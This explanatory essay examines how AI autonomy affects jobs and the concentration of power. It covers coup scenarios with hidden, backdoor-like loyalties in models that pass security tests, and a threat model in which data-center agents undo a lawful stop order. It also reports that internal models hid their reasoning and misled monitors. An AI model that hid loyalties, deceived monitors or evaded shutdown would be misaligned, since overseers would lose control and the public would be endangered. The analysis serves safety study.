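In a simple model, labor is the only cost, wages stay the same and companies pass all savings on to customers. Let *g* be the gain in output per worker and *e* the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly sales respond to lower prices. Prices fall to 1/(1 + *g*) of their old level and sales grow by a factor of (1 + *g*)ᵉ. Since each worker now produces (1 + *g*) times as much, employment changes by a factor of

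(1 + *g*)ᵉ⁻¹

With a 25% gain in output per worker, the results are:

| Response of sales to lower prices | Elasticity | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −20% |
| Weak | 0.5 | −11% |
| Just enough to keep everyone employed | 1 | 0% |
| Strong | 2 | +25% |

The same table applies if an agent takes over a fifth of everyone's work. Each person then needs 80% of the time for the same output, so they produce 25% more. In this model, the effect on jobs depends on how much labor the AI saves and how customers respond, so a Level 2 assistant that speeds up all of the work by that much has the same effect as a Level 4 agent that does a fifth of it alone.

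Demand for freelance work can fall in some fields and rise in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

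Assistance can also move work from one occupation to another. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 messages from US users of ChatGPT. Among messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. In one of its examples, a salesperson uses AI to explore customer data that might once have gone to an analyst. This use is assistance for the salesperson but replaces some of the analyst's work. The messages don't show how often an analyst would otherwise have done the work, or whether anyone lost a job.

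Autonomy affects job loss most when an agent can do an entire job. Until then, growing demand for what a company sells can protect workers, because the company still needs people for the parts of the job that AI can't do. Once an agent can do the whole job, the company can meet new demand by running more agents, and workers lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

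## Scenarios and early signs of concentrated power

Soldiers, officials and taxpayers, like workers, have power because generals or governments need them. Morris and colleagues list concentration of power as a risk of Level 5, where AI could do such people's jobs without supervision. Nobody has yet used AI agents to seize a country, so the evidence is mostly argument, along with one small formal model and some statistics about who controls the technology.

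Power could become concentrated in two ways. A small group could use AI to take it, or people in general could lose it without anyone taking it, because institutions no longer depend on them.

### Coups without supporters

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report, that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation, even in established democracies.

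A head of state or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems, perhaps at first for ordinary reasons such as cost. If those systems obey the leader personally rather than the law, the leader no longer depends on people who might refuse an illegal order.

The people who build an AI could also give it a hidden loyalty to themselves. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, military robots pass their security tests and carry out a coup once the armed forces have deployed them. Because AI helps develop its successors, the loyalty could pass from one model to the next.

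A few people in an AI company or a government might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. They could use it to increase their power until they were able to stage a coup.

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI is the only scenario that clearly requires a high level of autonomy, because a person who has to approve each use of force can still refuse. A hidden loyalty comes from training, so even a chatbot could have one and slant its advice to suit its maker. The risk from exclusive access depends on how capable the AI is and who is allowed to use it. An AI that is very good at strategy but only answers questions could still greatly help someone plotting to seize power.

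Köbis and colleagues' experiments provide a little evidence that AI refuses less often than people do. But the experiments tested cheating for a few cents, which is far less serious than treason, and developers can train models to refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies set rules against helping with coups, audit their models for hidden loyalties and share access to the strongest systems among several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures concern whom an AI obeys and who can use it, rather than how independently it works.

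The coup scenario also requires that somebody has largely solved misalignment, the other harm at Level 5, at least to the point where AI reliably obeys the plotters. Otherwise, they would be giving military power to systems they can't trust, without enough human supporters to keep those systems in check, and a misaligned AI could take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but probably not a reckless one.

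### A stop order that agents can undo

A government could also lose control of its AI infrastructure without any robots or human conspirators. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a November 2026 threat model, describes five data-center agents that can jointly defeat a lawful stop order. In this scenario, the civilian authorities keep their legal powers and may even own the hardware, but they can no longer stop a program and keep it stopped.

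The agents in the model are simple. Each has fixed permissions and follows fixed rules, and none of them learns or plans. They act without asking a person each time, and they affect each other only through shared records.

In the worked example, the authorities grant the agents four emergency powers, each for a legitimate reason and each approved by a different office. No single power lets the agents defeat the stop order, but seven of the 16 possible combinations (including none at all) do: two of the six pairs, all four sets of three, and all four powers together. An office that reviews only its own decision would therefore find nothing wrong.

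Officials who notice the problem can issue the order again and halt every copy of the program they know about, but the agents can then create and start another. A lasting stop also has to cover copies that agents create later and remain in force when parts of the system fail, though this blocks some restarts that people would want.

Sahoo and Shenk, who built the model, distinguish this failure from a total loss of control over AI. A faction or a cloud provider could fully control the agents while the lawful government has no control, which is the situation Davidson and colleagues fear. However, the model doesn't include politics, so it supports only the narrower claim that simple agents with badly combined permissions are enough to defeat civilian control. This danger could therefore arise before Exceptional AGI, the capability that Morris and colleagues expect to unlock Level 5.

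### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose power even if nobody tried to take it. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without people. This dependence gives everyone some leverage, including those who never vote.

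The process begins when AI becomes cheaper or better than people at some of this work. Competition then pushes companies and governments to adopt it, because those that insist on close human oversight fall behind. As an institution comes to rely less on people, it has less reason to give them what they want. Losses in one area also make it harder for people to defend themselves in another. For instance, companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can spend more on lobbying against laws that would protect workers.

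The table summarizes the argument for each system. The last column is an inference from Kulveit and colleagues' argument, not their own judgement.

| System | Why it depends on people now | How AI could weaken the dependence | Could AI that only advises contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labor receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% | Income stops flowing mainly to workers, so companies have less reason to make what most people want | Somewhat, by guiding investment, hiring and purchases |
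| Culture | Ideas survive only if people adopt them and pass them on | AI creates, selects and spreads ideas, including ones that harm people | Yes, through companions, news summaries and suggested wording |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers | Taxes come from AI profits, and AI does the work of officials and security forces | Somewhat, by shaping which laws politicians pass and how they write them |

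Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, and tend to be less responsive to them. Taxing AI to pay everyone an income could make up for lost wages, but people would then depend on a state that didn't need their work or taxes, and they would have less influence over it.

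People could become richer while losing influence, so they might not notice the loss at first. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In a simplified model they illustrate, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages would be poor evidence that people are keeping their economic power.

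Gradual disempowerment does not require an AI to seek power or disobey. Each system could do exactly what its user asks while people's combined influence shrinks. Preventing misalignment in individual agents would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

### How advice could start the process

Kulveit and colleagues describe one stage, formally Level 2, in which elected politicians still make every decision but increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

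*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a campaign essay from Keep The Future Human, explains why people might stop exercising their own judgement. A chief executive whose competitors make faster decisions with AI feels pressure to use it too. The AI's advice repeatedly turns out to be good, but the executive can't follow its reasoning. Eventually the executive may do little more than click to approve.

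Bank staff came to defer to the credit scores that Engin and Hand describe in much the same way. Sharma and colleagues' search for disempowerment in chatbot conversations would probably miss an executive who follows sound advice, because no single conversation goes wrong.

This becomes more serious when thousands of officials consult the same few models. A human adviser's mistake or bias affects the decisions of the official they advise, but a bias in a shared model can affect the decisions of every official who consults it. Whoever trains those models also gains influence over decisions that are formally independent. This could happen without any increase in the models' autonomy.

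The expectation that AI will take over work can also do damage before AI is able to work alone. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and individuals have less reason to invest in a skill if they expect AI to replace it soon. Fewer people then learn the skill, which makes the switch to AI more likely. The drop in hiring of young workers in exposed occupations would fit this account, although the payroll data can't show whether employers acted on such expectations.

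People keep much more power when AI advises them than when it replaces them. Voters can remove a politician who follows bad advice, and the politician still needs their taxes. To take away this leverage, AI would have to be able to do most of the work of an economy or an army, which would require far more capable agents and probably more autonomous ones. Gradual disempowerment therefore seems to be a harm that can begin in advisory use and grow worse as people hand over more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of catastrophic AI risks, lists the AI's competency for this risk as "variable" and describes the risk as unintentional and caused by many systems together.

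### Whether institutions would change that fast

Both scenarios require governments and companies to hand a great deal of work to AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly but argue that people and organizations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI has an effect. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks.

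Kapoor and Narayanan had already set out a similar view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, and reject the common picture of AI as a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity.

The argument that society will adopt AI slowly is a good reply to the idea that a leader could quickly replace an army with AI, because armed forces take years to buy and test equipment, and legislators who control the budget would have many chances to object. It is a weaker reply to the danger of exclusive access, because a few people inside one company could misuse a powerful model without waiting for the rest of society to adopt it.

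Slow adoption would delay gradual disempowerment more than prevent it, since Kulveit and colleagues don't assume a sudden jump in what AI can do. Slow institutions could even make things worse, because regulators may take as long to respond to AI as hospitals and ministries take to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform rather than rely on slow adoption alone, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

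*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) more directly challenges gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues'. It argues that these scenarios assume, explicitly or not, that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But that loss of influence could itself interrupt progress. If millions of people lost their incomes, for example, governments might restrict AI while voters still had the power to make them, or AI companies might lose the customers who pay for new models.

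Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that companies would use their growing wealth to prevent such restrictions. Which side is right depends on whether people react before they lose the means to do so. No one can settle this by argument alone, but Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking three statistics that could help: AI's share of GDP as distinct from the shares of labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. The last two would measure autonomy quite directly, whereas the concentration figures that researchers already publish mostly concern computing power.

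### Who has the computing power

Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The share was probably still less than half with xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. This division between those who own computing power and those who use it may be a modest check on both, since a developer that misused its models could lose its supplier.

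The check could weaken if the two leading developers keep growing faster than everyone else. Epoch AI illustrates this with a simple calculation, in which they start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share after *t* years is then

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

which gives about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. This is an illustration rather than a forecast. Once two companies use most of the world's chips, they can't keep growing faster than the total. But the trend continued in 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a large data center belonging to its competitor xAI.

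The main reason for this concentration is cost. Epoch AI expects worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP, and few companies can invest at that scale. Much of the computing power that Google and Meta own runs recommender systems, such as the one that chooses posts for Instagram, rather than agents or chatbots.

Autonomy has a smaller, indirect effect on the concentration of power. Epoch AI reports that demand for the leading models grew very rapidly in 2026, particularly for coding and work done by agents. If agents become a larger part of the industry, the companies that make the best ones will be able to buy more chips with the revenue from sales, which would concentrate power further.

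### Spending, revenue and countries

The cost of competing with the leading developers is rising quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. A new company would need enormous funds to catch up, even to offer only a chatbot. Rising spending is therefore a sign of how much capable models cost, not how autonomous they are.

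According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Demand for agents explains some of this growth, so revenue is more closely linked to autonomy than chip ownership is. But one company's rapid growth doesn't show that the industry is becoming more concentrated, because its competitors may be growing as well. Measuring concentration would require comparable revenue figures for all the companies.

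The differences between countries are larger than those between the leading companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the US share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but a smaller share of the computing power because it relies more on weaker chips and faces export controls.

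Money and trade policy explain this gap in computing power between countries much better than AI autonomy does. The same chips can run translation apps or agents, so export controls restrict both uses. The gap could still affect who benefits from autonomous AI later, because a country with more computing power can run more agents at once.

These figures also measure control over a resource, not political power. An oil company can dominate its market without being able to overthrow a government, and a cloud company that owns a fifth of the world's chips still has to obey the law. High concentration makes Davidson and colleagues' scenario of exclusive access easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that anyone is attempting it.

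### Models that stay inside the company

Only developers with enough computing power could build the strongest models, and their release decisions determine who else can use them. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. More than two dozen sources described debates about whether to keep the strongest future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Neither company has announced such a policy.

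According to these sources, researchers found the internal models difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. This indicator is therefore more relevant to misalignment and autonomy than the chip figures are, because an AI that evades control is most dangerous when it can act. Capability also matters, since employees would worry less about a weak model that behaved the same way. Cost explains why so few companies face the decision.

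Keeping a dangerous model inside the company would protect the public from some kinds of misuse. But it would also give a small group exclusive access to that AI, which Davidson and colleagues warn about. A measure against one of the harms at Level 5 could therefore make the other more likely. Several employees told Mills that executives, who would be among those with access, had lost touch with how serious the safety risks were.

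Keeping a misaligned model internal might not contain the misalignment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's internal tests, supports this. Anthropic says it may slow down or hold back even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and OpenAI says its new safety requirements could delay releases.

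Some people see a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal, while outsiders use products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Customers would get many of the benefits, but the companies would decide which of the models' abilities others could use.
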